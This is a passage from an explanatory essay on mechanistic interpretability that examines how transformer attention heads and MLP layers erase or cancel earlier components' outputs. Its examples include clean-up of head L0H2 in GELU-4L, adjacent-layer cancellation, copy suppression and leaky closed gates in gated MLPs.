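Suppose L0H2 writes (4, −1), (4, 0) and (4, 1) at the first three positions of a text. At the third position, a clean-up head attends to these positions with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It reads the weighted average, (4, −0.3), and writes (−4, 0.3). Adding this to the (4, 1) that L0H2 wrote at the third position gives (0, 1.3).

The projection ratio of this result on (4, 1) is 1.3/17, or about 0.08, so the head seems to have removed 92% of L0H2's output. But only the second coordinate differs between positions, and it has grown from 1 to 1.3. The head has removed the part common to all positions and left the information specific to this one, with some interference from the others. If something similar happens in GELU-4L, the 90.7% figure overstates how much information the six heads remove.

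This mechanism requires L0H2's output to be similar across the positions that the clean-up heads attend to. The researchers aren't sure what L0H2 does, but they think it resembles heads that carry information about position. The output of such a head depends on a token's position, not on which token it is. If that output changes only gradually along the text, a clean-up head that attends to recent tokens would read nearly the right vector.

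An experiment with a different purpose gives some support to this idea. Janiak and colleagues built four prompts to show how DLA can mislead, and on these prompts they replaced L0H2's input with unrelated text of the same length. The head's direct contribution to the logits barely changed, but the same replacement strongly affected the four other heads they tested for each prompt. So L0H2's output seems to depend very little on the words in the text, at least along the directions that matter for those predictions.

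This explanation is still an inference, because Janiak and colleagues don't report where the six heads attend or how much L0H2's output varies between positions. A researcher could test it by splitting the patch in two. One patch would remove L0H2's output from the clean-up heads' value input only at their own position, and the other would remove it only at all earlier positions. If the heads mostly erase what they read from earlier positions, the second patch should stop most of the erasure.

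### Is freeing space the reason?

If L0H2 writes nearly the same vector everywhere, erasing that vector frees little more than one of the residual stream's 512 dimensions. Six heads would each have to use part of their limited capacity to do this, which seems an inefficient way to make room unless it barely interferes with their other work.

The model might instead remove the vector because leaving it in place would make its predictions worse. L0H2's output happens to align with the unembedding directions of a few tokens, including "bottom" and "Church", so it would tend to make these tokens more likely in texts where they don't belong. The direct effects of L0H2 and the clean-up heads on the logits tend to have opposite signs, which is consistent with this explanation.

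*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a theoretical paper, shows that some transformers need to delete information for reasons other than freeing space. It studies universal transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly. If a layer writes 3 to part of the residual stream on one pass and adds 5 on the next, it will read 8 when it should read 5. Intermediate values must therefore be reset to zero, and the paper gives constructions for writing, reading and deleting them. GELU-4L runs each layer only once, so it doesn't have this exact problem. But a later head in any transformer can misread a direction that still contains an old value, even if most of the stream is empty.

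Adding L0H2's output back into the residual stream just after the layer 2 heads would help to distinguish these explanations. If this made the predictions worse mainly through the direct path to the logits, the erasure probably served to keep L0H2's output from distorting the predictions. If the predictions got worse because later heads and MLPs behaved differently, those components depended on the direction being clear. To show that the model reuses the space, a researcher would also have to find a later component that writes different information along the same direction.

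### Larger models

At the BlackboxNLP workshop in November 2024, Janiak and colleagues noted that they had studied a single model and a specific head. L0H2 was also the most interesting of the components they examined, so we can't infer much from it about how common clean-up is, even in GELU-4L. Nobody seems to have published the same measurements for individual heads in a larger model, and the closest evidence is about whole layers.

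Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared what each layer of Llama 3.1 70B writes with what the stream already contains. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, and ran most of their experiments on ten mathematics problems. The similarity was close to zero at the first layer and mostly positive in the next few. It was then largely negative for the rest of the first half of the model, which they interpret as erasing. Around the middle, the similarity became positive again, and layers began to strengthen what was already there.

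This pattern fits the idea that large models delete a lot of information, but the measurement is very coarse. It doesn't identify which earlier component's output a layer opposes. Csordás and colleagues also caution that the simple reading of positive and negative values may not hold for features in superposition. If a layer both erases old features and writes new ones, the new ones don't show up in the measure. For example, a layer that adds (−1, 3) to a stream of (10, 0) has a cosine similarity of −0.32, although most of what it writes is new.

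*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) connects the removal to a particular source, the neighbouring layer. It compares the outputs of pairs of layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, while layers further apart did not. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model.

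If two neighbouring layers write vectors of equal length, a cosine similarity of −0.2 corresponds to a projection ratio of −0.2. In that case, the later layer removes about a fifth of what the earlier one wrote, compared with about nine-tenths of L0H2's output in GELU-4L. The opposing component makes up only 4% of the squared length of the later layer's output.

The effect is nevertheless unlikely to be an accident. For random vectors in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, a cosine similarity of −0.1 would be more than six standard deviations from zero. In OLMo 7B, which has public training checkpoints, the pattern was absent after 5% of training, had begun to appear by 21% and then became stronger. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Like the patching result in GELU-4L, this shows that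 the later layer responds to what the earlier one wrote. Both attention heads and MLPs took part.

However, Patrawala and colleagues doubt that a need for space explains this timing. If a layer's output were removed to free space, any later layer could remove it, after several others had used it. In these models the next layer starts removing it, so only one layer can use the removed part. They suggest that each layer writes candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit. L0H2's output, which stays in the stream until layer 2, fits the original idea of temporary storage better.

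The two families without the pattern were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi. This is consistent with what Janiak and colleagues found in GELU-4L, which has a GPT-2-style architecture, because a comparison of whole layers can easily miss the removal of one head's output. Suppose a layer has eight heads that write perpendicular vectors of length 1, and an MLP whose output is perpendicular to these and as long as their sum. The layer's total output then has a squared length of 16. If a later layer writes a vector as long as that total, which removes 90% of one head's output and is otherwise perpendicular to the first layer's output, the cosine similarity between the two layers' outputs is −0.9/16, or about −0.06. Patrawala and colleagues would not count this as a correction, because their threshold is −0.1 or below.

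## How shared duties hide clean-up

Janiak and colleagues noticed the clean-up in GELU-4L because they followed L0H2's output through the whole model. A researcher who started from the clean-up heads could easily miss it. The heads also do other work, which swamps the clean-up in their output (dilution), and six of them share the removal, so no single one looks like a clean-up head (division).

### Dilution

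Janiak and colleagues took 30 random texts from GELU-4L's training data. At every position, they used DLA to measure how much a head favoured the model's most likely next token over its second most likely one. In the first version of the study, which had roughly 30,000 data points, the summed effect of the six clean-up heads had a correlation of only −0.159 with L0H2's effect. If the heads only erased L0H2's output, and did so perfectly, the correlation would be −1.

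The researchers suggested that the clean-up heads might perform many unrelated tasks. To set these aside, they calculated only the part of each head's output that came directly from L0H2. For head h at position i, this part is

Σ_k B^h_ik ŷ_k N_h

Here ŷ_k is L0H2's output at position k after layer 2's normalisation, B^h_ik is head h's attention from position i to position k, and N_h is head h's OV matrix. The researchers applied DLA to these parts and summed the results across the six heads. This time the correlation with L0H2's effect was −0.716.

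In the later version, they ran the model once normally and once with L0H2's output set to zero, then took the difference between the clean-up heads' outputs. This gave a very similar correlation of −0.702.

A made-up example shows how other work can hide a perfectly regular clean-up. Each number is an effect on the difference between two logits.

| Position | L0H2 | Clean-up part | Other work | Clean-up heads' total |
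|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −0.9 | +4 | +3.1 |
| 2 | −1 | +0.9 | +4 | +4.9 |
| 3 | +1 | −0.9 | −4 | −4.9 |
| 4 | −1 | +0.9 | −4 | −3.1 |

The clean-up part cancels 90% of L0H2's effect at all four positions, so its correlation with that effect is −1. But the heads' total has the opposite sign to L0H2's effect at only two of the four positions, as expected by chance, and its correlation with that effect is −0.22.

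The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how diluted the clean-up is in GELU-4L. Write W for L0H2's effect, C for the clean-up part and R for the rest of the clean-up heads' effect, so that their total is T = C + R. Suppose R is uncorrelated with W. Then T varies together with W only through C, and

correlation of T and W = (correlation of C and W) × (standard deviation of C) / (standard deviation of T)

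With the two measured correlations, the ratio of standard deviations is 0.159/0.716, or about 22%. The ratio of variances is the square of this, about 5%. If C and R are also uncorrelated with each other, the other 95% of the variance in the heads' direct effect comes from work unrelated to erasing L0H2.

The estimate is sensitive to the assumption about R. If C and R are still taken to be uncorrelated, a correlation of just +0.1 between R and W would give the clean-up part 12% of the total variance, and a correlation of −0.1 would give it only 0.7%. A small negative correlation is quite possible because about 15% of the removal in layer 2 doesn't depend on direct V-composition, and that part would count as other work. A positive correlation could arise if L0H2 and the clean-up heads both favour common tokens.

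In the later version, the clean-up part varies about 87% as much as the L0H2 effect it erases. This ratio is the slope of the best-fit line between the two (−0.613) divided by their correlation (−0.702). If it also holds for the first version's data, the six heads' total effect varies about four times as much as L0H2's, so the clean-up is hard to see mainly because the heads do so much else.

These figures describe only direct effects on the logits. Layer 2 is the third of four layers, and later components may use much of what its heads write, without that output favouring either of the two tokens. The clean-up part could therefore be more or less than 5% of what the heads write to the residual stream.

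Dilution would also mislead someone who studied a clean-up head by reading the texts on which it writes most strongly, because those texts would mostly show its other functions. He et al. describe a similar difficulty with attention patterns, which can mislead when a head's other computations interfere with the one under study.

### Division

The six clean-up heads together remove a median of 90.7% of L0H2's output. If they contributed equally, each would remove about 15%, and a search for individual heads that erase at least half of an earlier head's output would find none of them.

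A share of 15% can look like chance on a single text. If a clean-up head's output is as long as L0H2's, a projection ratio of −0.15 means a cosine similarity of −0.15. That would be unusual for random directions in a 512-dimensional stream, where the standard deviation of the cosine is about 0.044. But if the clean-up head's output is twice as long, the cosine similarity is only −0.075, and roughly one random direction in eleven would be at least that far from zero. The negative sign is convincing only because it persists across many texts.

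Ablating one head at a time can also make the clean-up seem unimportant. About 0.12 of L0H2's output remains after the attention heads of layer 2. Without one clean-up head, about 0.27 would remain, and without all six, about 1.03. If we assume for illustration that the harm to the model's predictions grows with the square of what remains, ablating all six heads adds about 18 times as much harm as ablating one. The sum of six single ablations would then capture only a third of the effect.

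*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that if heads are in superposition, ablating one disrupts several unrelated functions at once. The experiment then shows that the head matters but not what it does. The same would be true of a polysemantic head that shared none of its functions with other heads. If a clean-up head's other work matters more than its 15% share of the clean-up, the damage from ablating it will mostly reflect that other work.

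Division and dilution also make each other worse. Suppose the six heads contribute equally, their clean-up parts rise and fall together, and their other effects are independent. When the heads are summed, the clean-up parts add up while the other effects partly cancel, so clean-up is easier to detect in the sum than in any one head. In a single head, clean-up would account for less than 1% of the variance, and the correlation between the head's total effect and L0H2's would be only about −0.07.

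Starting from the head that writes the information, L0H2, avoids both problems. The projection ratio of the residual stream on L0H2's output adds up what all six heads remove and ignores everything they write in perpendicular directions. A researcher doesn't need to know in advance which heads remove the information, or how many do.

### Four explanations for the sharing

Dilution and division follow from the measurements regardless of why the heads share clean-up. Janiak and colleagues didn't test whether superposition is the reason. The six heads could also be separately polysemantic or redundant, or L0H2 might write to a subspace too large for one head to clear.

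These explanations predict different results from removing heads and from decomposing the layer into units.

| Explanation | Remove one head | Remove all six heads | Decompose the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Some erasure is lost and several other behaviours are partly damaged | Erasure stops and the damage to shared behaviours is more than the sum of the single removals | One erasing unit on six heads, with other units on overlapping groups of heads and more units than heads |
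| Separate polysemantic heads | The head's other behaviours and its own piece of the erasure disappear | The losses from the single removals add up | One small erasing unit in each head, with other units also confined to single heads |
| Redundancy | The missing erasure barely affects predictions | The missing erasure clearly harms predictions | One erasing unit on six heads, with no need for other units to overlap |
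| Large subspace | One part of L0H2's output remains in full | Every part remains | Several erasing units that read different directions |

The projection ratio can't distinguish between these explanations. The six heads are in the same layer, so none can respond when another is missing. Removing a head therefore changes the ratio just after layer 2 by exactly that head's contribution, whichever is right. Researchers would have to measure something else, such as the effect on predictions or which part of L0H2's output comes back.

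#### Superposition

The evidence for dilution shows that the heads have other work, but not that they share it, and nobody has counted the units in this layer. The erasure may also use little of the heads' capacity. L0H2 seems to write nearly the same vector at every position, and if it does, a head needs only about one of its 64 dimensions to erase that vector.

A head can cancel such a vector wherever it attends, so each of the six heads could attend where its main work requires and also subtract some of L0H2's output. This would produce both dilution and division without any shortage of heads. It is only an inference from L0H2's apparent behaviour, but it makes superposition seem less necessary.

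#### Separate polysemantic heads

Heads with several tasks seem to be common. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Kissane and colleagues examined the ten autoencoder features that each head in GPT-2 Small contributed to most. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks. The true figure could be lower, because they may have missed some heads with a single, more abstract task. They also confirmed, without using autoencoders, that one head has two tasks, by building artificial texts for each task and ablating the heads in that head's layer.

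He et al. cite a related survey by some of the same researchers, which they say found that attempts to interpret more than 90% of GPT-2's heads failed. They count this as evidence for superposition, but a head can be hard to interpret simply because it has several jobs of its own.

The six heads in GELU-4L seem to erase L0H2's output together, though each might handle a different direction. All six have consistently negative projection ratios. This fits poorly with the version of the explanation in which the heads take turns, each erasing in its own kind of context. Most of them would then do nothing at a typical position, and their median ratios would be near zero.

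#### Redundancy

If the six heads were strictly redundant, any one of them could do all the clean-up. This can't be true in layer 2, because a head that removes 15% still removes 15% when the other five are gone. The heads could be redundant in a weaker sense if the model tolerates some leftover information or later components remove it. The ratio keeps falling after layer 2, so later components might take over some of the clean-up.

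The model may also have divided the erasure among heads for no particular reason, because only the total affects later components. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* supports this with transformers trained on artificial sequences that require tracking several independent hidden factors. The factors occupy perpendicular subspaces, so separate heads could easily have handled them, but the task constrains only the heads' combined contribution to each factor. Some heads specialised in one factor, some worked together on one, and others contributed to several. The arrangement depended on the structure of the data, the number of heads and the course of training.

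Weight decay, a common training penalty on squared weights, doesn't necessarily favour concentrating the erasure either. Suppose a head erases one direction with strength c, using a value weight and an output weight whose product is c. The penalty is smallest when both weights are √c, which gives c + c = 2c. One head with a strength of 0.9 therefore adds a penalty of 1.8, and six heads with a strength of 0.15 add 0.3 each, which also totals 1.8. Jermyn and colleagues use the same property of factored matrices to apply their nuclear-norm penalty efficiently.

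#### A subspace too large for one head

If GELU-4L's heads have the usual size, L0H2 can write to at most 64 dimensions. Another head of that size could in principle erase them all, but it would then have no dimensions left for other work. Clean-up might therefore need more dimensions than any one head has free, whereas six heads sharing the work equally would each use only about 11.

Suppose L0H2 writes (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The six clean-up heads could each erase one coordinate completely, or each erase a sixth of every coordinate. Each head has a projection ratio of −1/6 either way. If one head is missing, the first arrangement leaves (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the second leaves 1/6 in every coordinate. Both remainders have a projection ratio of 1/6, but the first has length 1 and the second has length 0.41. A researcher could therefore tell the arrangements apart by measuring the remainder's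 length and direction.

Bushnaq and colleagues found a division somewhat like this in their four-layer model. One pair of query and key subcomponents makes most of a layer's six heads attend to earlier punctuation, line breaks and similar tokens. Two of the heads mainly attend a few tokens back, and another attends much further back. The subspaces the heads read from aren't very similar, though the ones they write to overlap somewhat more than random subspaces would. But these heads collect information rather than erase it, and an almost constant output from L0H2 wouldn't fill enough dimensions to need dividing among heads.

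### Tests that could settle it

No published study seems to have tested whether superposition hides clean-up in GELU-4L or any other language model. Researchers could run a simple first test using the vector that the formula for the clean-up part gives for each head.

In superposition, a head that reads L0H2's output may write unwanted side effects along with the erasure, because its OV circuit also serves other units. The other heads would then have to cancel them. For example, suppose L0H2 writes (1, 0), one clean-up head writes (−0.5, 0.8), and another writes (−0.5, −0.8). Together the two clean-up heads write (−1, 0), which erases L0H2's output completely, but most of what each one writes is orthogonal to that output. If the six heads' vectors in GELU-4L contained large side effects that cancelled in the sum, that would be evidence against six independent erasers.

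Finding such side effects wouldn't be enough to establish superposition. If only the heads' sum matters, as in *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, they could arise even with fewer units than heads. A researcher would also have to show that the layer has more than eight units and that the clean-up heads share their other work.

To study the other work, Luger and colleagues suggest taking a polysemantic head, finding weights for several new heads that each carry out one of its behaviours, and checking that the new heads together reproduce the original's output. For a clean-up head, one new head would erase L0H2's output and the others would carry out the remaining behaviours. Any OV matrix can be split into two parts that add up to it, so reproducing the output wouldn't prove much by itself. It would be more informative to check whether each remaining behaviour still works when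 the other five clean-up heads are removed. If it does, the head is probably polysemantic without superposition.

Decomposing the whole layer could show the overlap more directly, but existing methods have limitations. A multitoken transcoder might find an erasing feature with loadings on all six heads, but both superposition and redundancy predict this, so it wouldn't distinguish between them. The transcoder would also split a larger erasure into several features.

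Parameter decomposition has an advantage for counting units. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents by a factor of eight, and the number the method used stayed about the same. The transcoders they compared it with used more features whenever more were available. But some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents still matter. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also notes this limitation. An erasure spread thinly over many subcomponents might be one of these combinations.

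Clean-up also involves two layers. A decomposition of layer 2 alone could show what its heads read and write, but not that they are erasing something L0H2 wrote. Bushnaq et al. haven't yet studied how subcomponents interact across attention layers. He et al. tried to find Lorsa units that worked together through Q- or K-composition, but their early attempts failed. They leave a systematic search for composition, including V-composition, to future work.

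## Other reasons why components write against each other

A negative projection ratio doesn't show why one component writes against another. Even if the ratio is negative on nearly every text, the cause may not be clean-up, since a head can cancel the output of another head in the same layer without reading it.

In GELU-4L, Janiak and colleagues could rule out the simplest alternative explanations, because most of the removal stopped when they removed L0H2's output from the clean-up heads' value input. In larger models, the evidence that components write against each other comes mostly from heads that correct predictions and from layers that shrink much of what they read.

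### Correcting a prediction

Given the text "All's fair in love and", some components of GPT-2 Small predict "love" again because the word has already appeared. Head 7 in layer 10 (L10H7) then lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes lowering the logits of such repeated words as the head's main role.

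Components in earlier layers write a prediction of "love" to the residual stream at the position of "and". L10H7 reads this prediction through its query and attends to the earlier "love". Its OV circuit then converts that "love" into a vector that lowers the logit of "love".

The projection ratio can't distinguish this from clean-up. Suppose a copying head writes (3, 1), where the first coordinate raises the logit of "love", and L10H7 writes (−2, 0). The ratio is −6/10, so L10H7 seems to erase 60% of the copying head's output.

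The head's weights support the three-step account. McDougall and colleagues calculated how L10H7 would change every logit if it attended to only one token. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token's own logit was among the ten that fell the most. They also gave the QK circuit a query that predicts a single token and compared its scores for every possible source token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the predicted token got the highest score.

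To estimate how much of the head's behavior this explains, they kept only its tendency to lower the logit of a token it attends to, and only for the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They replaced the rest of its output with averages. This preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's output probabilities, but similar ablations preserved more than half of the effect for many other late heads, which makes the figure weaker evidence than it seems. Measured by the size of the changes in loss, the same ablation preserved only 45% of L10H7's effect.

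It is also unclear exactly how L10H7 recognises a prediction. When McDougall and colleagues calculated its attention using only the directions that raise each token's logit, they preserved 25% of its effect. Including related words and adjusting the scores for each token increased this to 61%.

L10H7 probably doesn't free space for later components, because it is in the eleventh of twelve layers and most of its effect on the loss comes through the direct path to the logits. Removing that direct effect changes the model from slightly overconfident to underconfident. McDougall and colleagues suggest that such heads might form to prevent overconfidence or to counteract crude copying. The heads might instead offset a tendency to repeat the current token, which arises because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. But Pythia models, which use separate matrices, also show copy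 suppression, though it is weaker.

The heads that erase L0H2's output might also protect the model's predictions, so their purpose alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. The mechanisms differ more clearly, and the following table shows what to expect from an idealised head of each type.

| Change | Clean-up head | Copy-suppression head |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the earlier output from the head's value input | Stops opposing that output | Still lowers the token's logit |
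| Remove the earlier output from the head's query input | Still opposes it, if attention stays the same | Attends much less to the token's earlier appearance |
| Use a text where the predicted token hasn't appeared | Still opposes the earlier output | Has no earlier appearance to attend to |

McDougall and colleagues have some evidence for the second row. Using sentences about two people, they split the difference between L10H7's attention scores for the two names into contributions from earlier components. The largest contributions came from earlier name-copying heads through the query and from the first MLP through the key. The vector that L10H7 writes therefore comes mainly from the name's own position, while the earlier heads help determine where L10H7 attends.

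L10H7 also doesn't write the exact negative of the prediction. In a text about "private prisons", it lowers the logit of "prison" as well. When L10H7 attended strongly to a token and that token was among the ten it suppressed most, it often suppressed another token the most. In 90% of the cases where it did, the other token was a close variant, such as the same word with a different ending or capitalisation.

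### Rejecting a proposal

Patrawala and colleagues propose that each layer removes unsuitable features written by the layer before it. Their example is the token "202" in "1,808,202". One layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next could use the surrounding text to remove the wrong ones.

They didn't test the idea directly, but some of their results fit it. Corrections were most common on tokens whose meaning depends on context, such as numbers, dates and punctuation. In Llama 3.1 8B, they counted an average of 12.41 corrections on a newline and 7.63 on "sustainability". Tokens later in a text also had more corrections, about one more for every 1,000 tokens of context.

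MLPs do most of the correcting. They tend to write against the previous layer's MLP and the attention output just before them, whereas the attention outputs of different layers tend to point in similar directions. The fact that components write against each other is therefore weak evidence for clean-up heads, because those heads are part of the attention layers.

Patrawala and colleagues argue that the correction is selective. They base this on a layer's Jacobian, a matrix that describes how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. As with a head's OV matrix, an eigenvalue of −1 means that the layer cancels a change along that direction, while a positive eigenvalue means that it reinforces the change. (The researchers first made the matrix symmetric, so that its eigenvectors are perpendicular.)

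Of the fifty eigenvectors that accounted for the most of the previous layer's output, many had eigenvalues near −1 and others had eigenvalues near 0.5, so the layer doesn't shrink every part of that output equally. But this doesn't show that the layer responds to that output in particular, because it might respond in the same way to any input.

### Attention, co-writing and damping

Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, tested that possibility. They began by dividing the next layer's output into parts. Let v be what the previous layer wrote at some token. They calculated the output of the next layer's MLP once as normal and once with v subtracted from its input. They then measured three quantities, all expressed as projection ratios on v:

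A = ratio of the attention output

C = ratio of the MLP's output when v is missing from its input

D = C minus the ratio of the MLP's output when v is present

C is called co-writing, because it is what the MLP writes along v without having read v. D is called damping, because it is the amount by which reading v reduces what the MLP writes along v. The attention and MLP outputs add up to the layer's output, so

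ratio of the next layer's output on v = A + C − D

The layers cancel when the damping is greater than the sum of the other two quantities. The table gives averages for six of the sixteen models, taken over roughly the part of each network where Patrawala and colleagues found the most cancellation.

| Model | Attention (A) | Co-writing (C) | Damping (D) | A + C − D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.022 | 0.275 | 0.497 | −0.244 |
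| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.060 | 0.208 | 0.336 | −0.189 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.007 | 0.148 | 0.276 | −0.135 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.006 | 0.135 | 0.177 | −0.036 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.036 | 0.160 | 0.361 | −0.165 |
| GPT-2 | 0.140 | 0.179 | 0.141 | 0.178 |

(One total differs by 0.001 because of rounding.)

In every model in the table, the MLP writes against v because it has read v. GPT-2 looked like an exception to adjacent-layer cancellation only because its attention and co-writing outweigh the damping. Patrawala and colleagues also found that a layer could start to reinforce the previous layer's output once they removed that output from the layer's input. The split explains this, because removing v stops the damping but leaves the co-writing.

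The amount of cancellation is also smaller than it first seemed. Dam and Gopalakrishnan ran the earlier study's published code on Llama 3.1 8B and got an average cosine similarity of −0.133 in the most affected part of the network, where the study had reported about −0.2. If neighbouring outputs have equal length, a layer there removes about an eighth of the previous layer's output rather than a fifth. The strongest pair of layers reached −0.229, and the average over all neighbouring pairs was only −0.034.

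These comparisons depend on how researchers treat the parts of a layer's output that are the same at every token. For the table, Dam and Gopalakrishnan subtracted each layer's average output and ignored five dimensions with unusually large values. In Phi-3-mini, these adjustments changed the average cosine similarity from +0.083 to −0.052.

The adjustment makes sense for comparing layers, but it could hide the kind of clean-up found in GELU-4L. L0H2 seems to write nearly the same vector everywhere, so subtracting the average would remove most of that vector from the measurement, along with the part of the later heads' output that erases it.

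### Closed gates that leak

Most recent language models use gated MLPs. Each neuron in a gated MLP reads the normalised stream z in two ways and writes

φ(g · z) (u · z) d

The neuron reads along the direction u and writes along d. The direction g controls a gate, which is closed when g · z is zero or negative. The function φ is usually SiLU or GELU, neither of which is exactly zero when the gate is closed. SiLU, for example, falls as low as −0.278.

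Suppose a neuron reads and writes along the same direction, with u and d both of length 1, and the stream has a value of 2 along it. If the gate score is 3, SiLU gives about 2.86 and the neuron adds 5.7 along that direction. If the score is −1, SiLU gives −0.27 and the neuron subtracts 0.54, which is 27% of what it read, even though a negative score is supposed to switch it off.

Between 53% and 91% of the neurons that Dam and Gopalakrishnan examined in the middle layers of gated models write at least partly along the direction they read. At a typical token, 62% to 83% of gates are closed. The small subtractions add up, so a gated MLP removes 15% to 46% of an average direction in the stream. The effect varies widely between directions, and the MLP amplifies between a fifth and a third of them.

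In all ten gated models, these closed neurons account for 71% to 140% of the damping of the previous layer's output. The share can exceed 100% because open neurons of the same type have the opposite effect.

MLPs without gates need a different mechanism. In GPT-2 and Pythia-160m, the damping comes from active neurons that write in the opposite direction to the one they read. Elhage and colleagues took such neurons as suggestive evidence of memory management. The neurons may manage memory in some cases, but the same weights can also shrink the stream as a whole.

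#### Does the MLP single out the previous layer's output?

If an MLP rejects unsuitable proposals from the previous layer, it should respond more strongly to them than to other vectors. Dam and Gopalakrishnan compared the MLP's response to the previous layer's output at the current token with its response to the same layer's output at another token. In all ten gated models, the MLP damped the other token's output as much or slightly more. In nine of the ten, its damping of the current token's output was within 9% of its damping of a random direction.

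They also repeated the Jacobian analysis on the whole layer. For the previous layer's output, 37% of the fifty main eigenvectors had eigenvalues below −0.75 and 29% had eigenvalues above 0.25. For another token's output, the figures were 41% and 16%. The mix of strong cancellation and reinforcement that looked selective therefore also appears with another token's output, which there was no reason to cancel at that position.

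This comparison is a good way to distinguish general shrinking from clean-up. Researchers could apply it to GELU-4L by adding the same random vector to the clean-up heads' value input at every position and measuring how much of that vector the heads reverse. If the heads reverse 90% of most random vectors, they shrink the stream in general, but if they reverse little, they are responding to something specific about L0H2's output.

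The closed-gate explanation can't account for the main removal in GELU-4L, because attention heads do it before layer 2's MLP runs. The explanation might help explain the smaller removal after that point, although GELU-4L's GPT-2-style MLPs would have to do the removing through active neurons instead of closed gates.

General shrinking also offers a simpler explanation for why cancellation is concentrated in neighbouring layers. The MLP two layers after an output damps it 90% to 95% as much, per unit of that output, as the next layer's MLP does. But by then the layer in between has removed part of the output and attention has written along the same direction, so the average cosine similarity is closer to zero.

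#### Removing the leak

To test whether closed gates cause the cancellation, Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B on another 249 million tokens. They gradually reduced the negative part of φ to zero in one version and left it unchanged in a control.

| | Before | After, without the leak | After, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of neighbouring outputs | −0.184 | +0.021 | −0.170 |
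| Damping | 0.336 | −0.002 | 0.320 |
| Co-writing | 0.208 | 0.082 | 0.202 |

The results were nearly the same for three orders of the training data. A single run with Llama-3.2-1B also changed from cancellation (−0.222) to reinforcement (+0.148), while its control still showed cancellation (−0.181).

This is strong evidence that the leak causes adjacent-layer cancellation in these two models. Co-writing also fell by more than half under the intervention, but that would by itself make cancellation stronger, so the disappearance of the damping must explain the change.

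It is less clear whether the shrinking is useful. Without the leak, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a loss of 2.888, compared with 2.723 for the control. Some of that gap may come from the disruption of changing a trained model, because the gap was still narrowing when training ended. In 51-million-parameter models trained from scratch, removing the leak made no detectable difference to the loss. But those models never developed cancellation between neighbouring layers, so this result can't show whether cancellation helps.

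The results don't rule out selective rejection either. They concern whole outputs and average directions, so a layer could still usefully reject a few particular features. Dam and Gopalakrishnan point out that testing this would require a dictionary of features.

### What attention contributes

The split between co-writing and damping applies only to the MLP. The attention term A combines what the attention heads would write along v anyway with how they respond to v. Dam and Gopalakrishnan don't separate these two parts, although clean-up heads would show up in the response to v.

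Their published figures allow a rough estimate of attention's response to v. In a separate check, they removed v from the input of the whole layer and measured the attention term again. Subtracting this value from the term's normal value gives the estimate.

| Model | A with v present | A with v removed | Response to v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | −0.087 | 0.010 | −0.097 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.060 | 0.009 | −0.069 |
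| OLMo-1B | −0.037 | 0.008 | −0.045 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.007 | 0.006 | −0.013 |
| GPT-2 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.009 |

In Gemma-2B, the attention heads together remove nearly 10% of the previous layer's output in response to reading it. This is about a third as much as the MLP removes, so attention's effect isn't always negligible. In most of the other gated models, the attention response is much smaller.

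This does not yet establish clean-up. Removing v changes the heads' queries and keys as well as their values, so part of the response may come from the heads attending to different positions. The heads might also shrink other vectors just as much. A researcher could check both possibilities by patching only the value inputs, as in GELU-4L, and repeating the test with a random vector.

Even then, like other comparisons of whole layers, the test could miss a few heads that erase the output of a single earlier head.

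### Opposing the whole stream

Csordás and colleagues found that layers in much of the first half of Llama 3.1 70B write against the entire stream, while layers in the second half reinforce it. From the same point, layers also write much smaller vectors relative to the length of the stream. Skipping one of these later layers has little effect on how the model processes later tokens, but it can still affect the prediction at the current token. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the current prediction. Strengthening what is already in the stream would fit that role.

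Opposition in the first half needn't remove information. Suppose the stream is (6, 8) and a layer writes (−0.6, −0.8). The cosine similarity is −1, but the new stream, (5.4, 7.2), points in the same direction as the old one. Later components read the stream after normalisation, which removes the difference in length, so they receive the same input. The only effect is that anything written later makes up a slightly larger share of the stream. According to Dam and Gopalakrishnan, the earlier work on neighbouring layers considered a related explanation based on normalisation and found it insufficient there.

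Closed gates could also contribute, because a neuron that subtracts part of what it reads writes against the stream. But the second half of Llama 3.1 70B has gated MLPs too, so closed gates can't by themselves explain why the direction of the effect changes. Dam and Gopalakrishnan didn't make this comparison, and their largest model had 8 billion parameters.

Another experiment by Csordás and colleagues comes closer to a test for clean-up. They subtracted one layer's output from the input of a later layer, without changing anything else, and measured how much the later layer's output changed. In some of the pairs that interacted strongly, the two layers were far apart, as clean-up after temporary storage would require. But they measured only the size of the change, so a later layer that uses the earlier output to calculate something new would look the same as one that erases it. Measuring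 the part of the change that lies along the earlier layer's output would distinguish these cases.

### Do leftovers do any harm?

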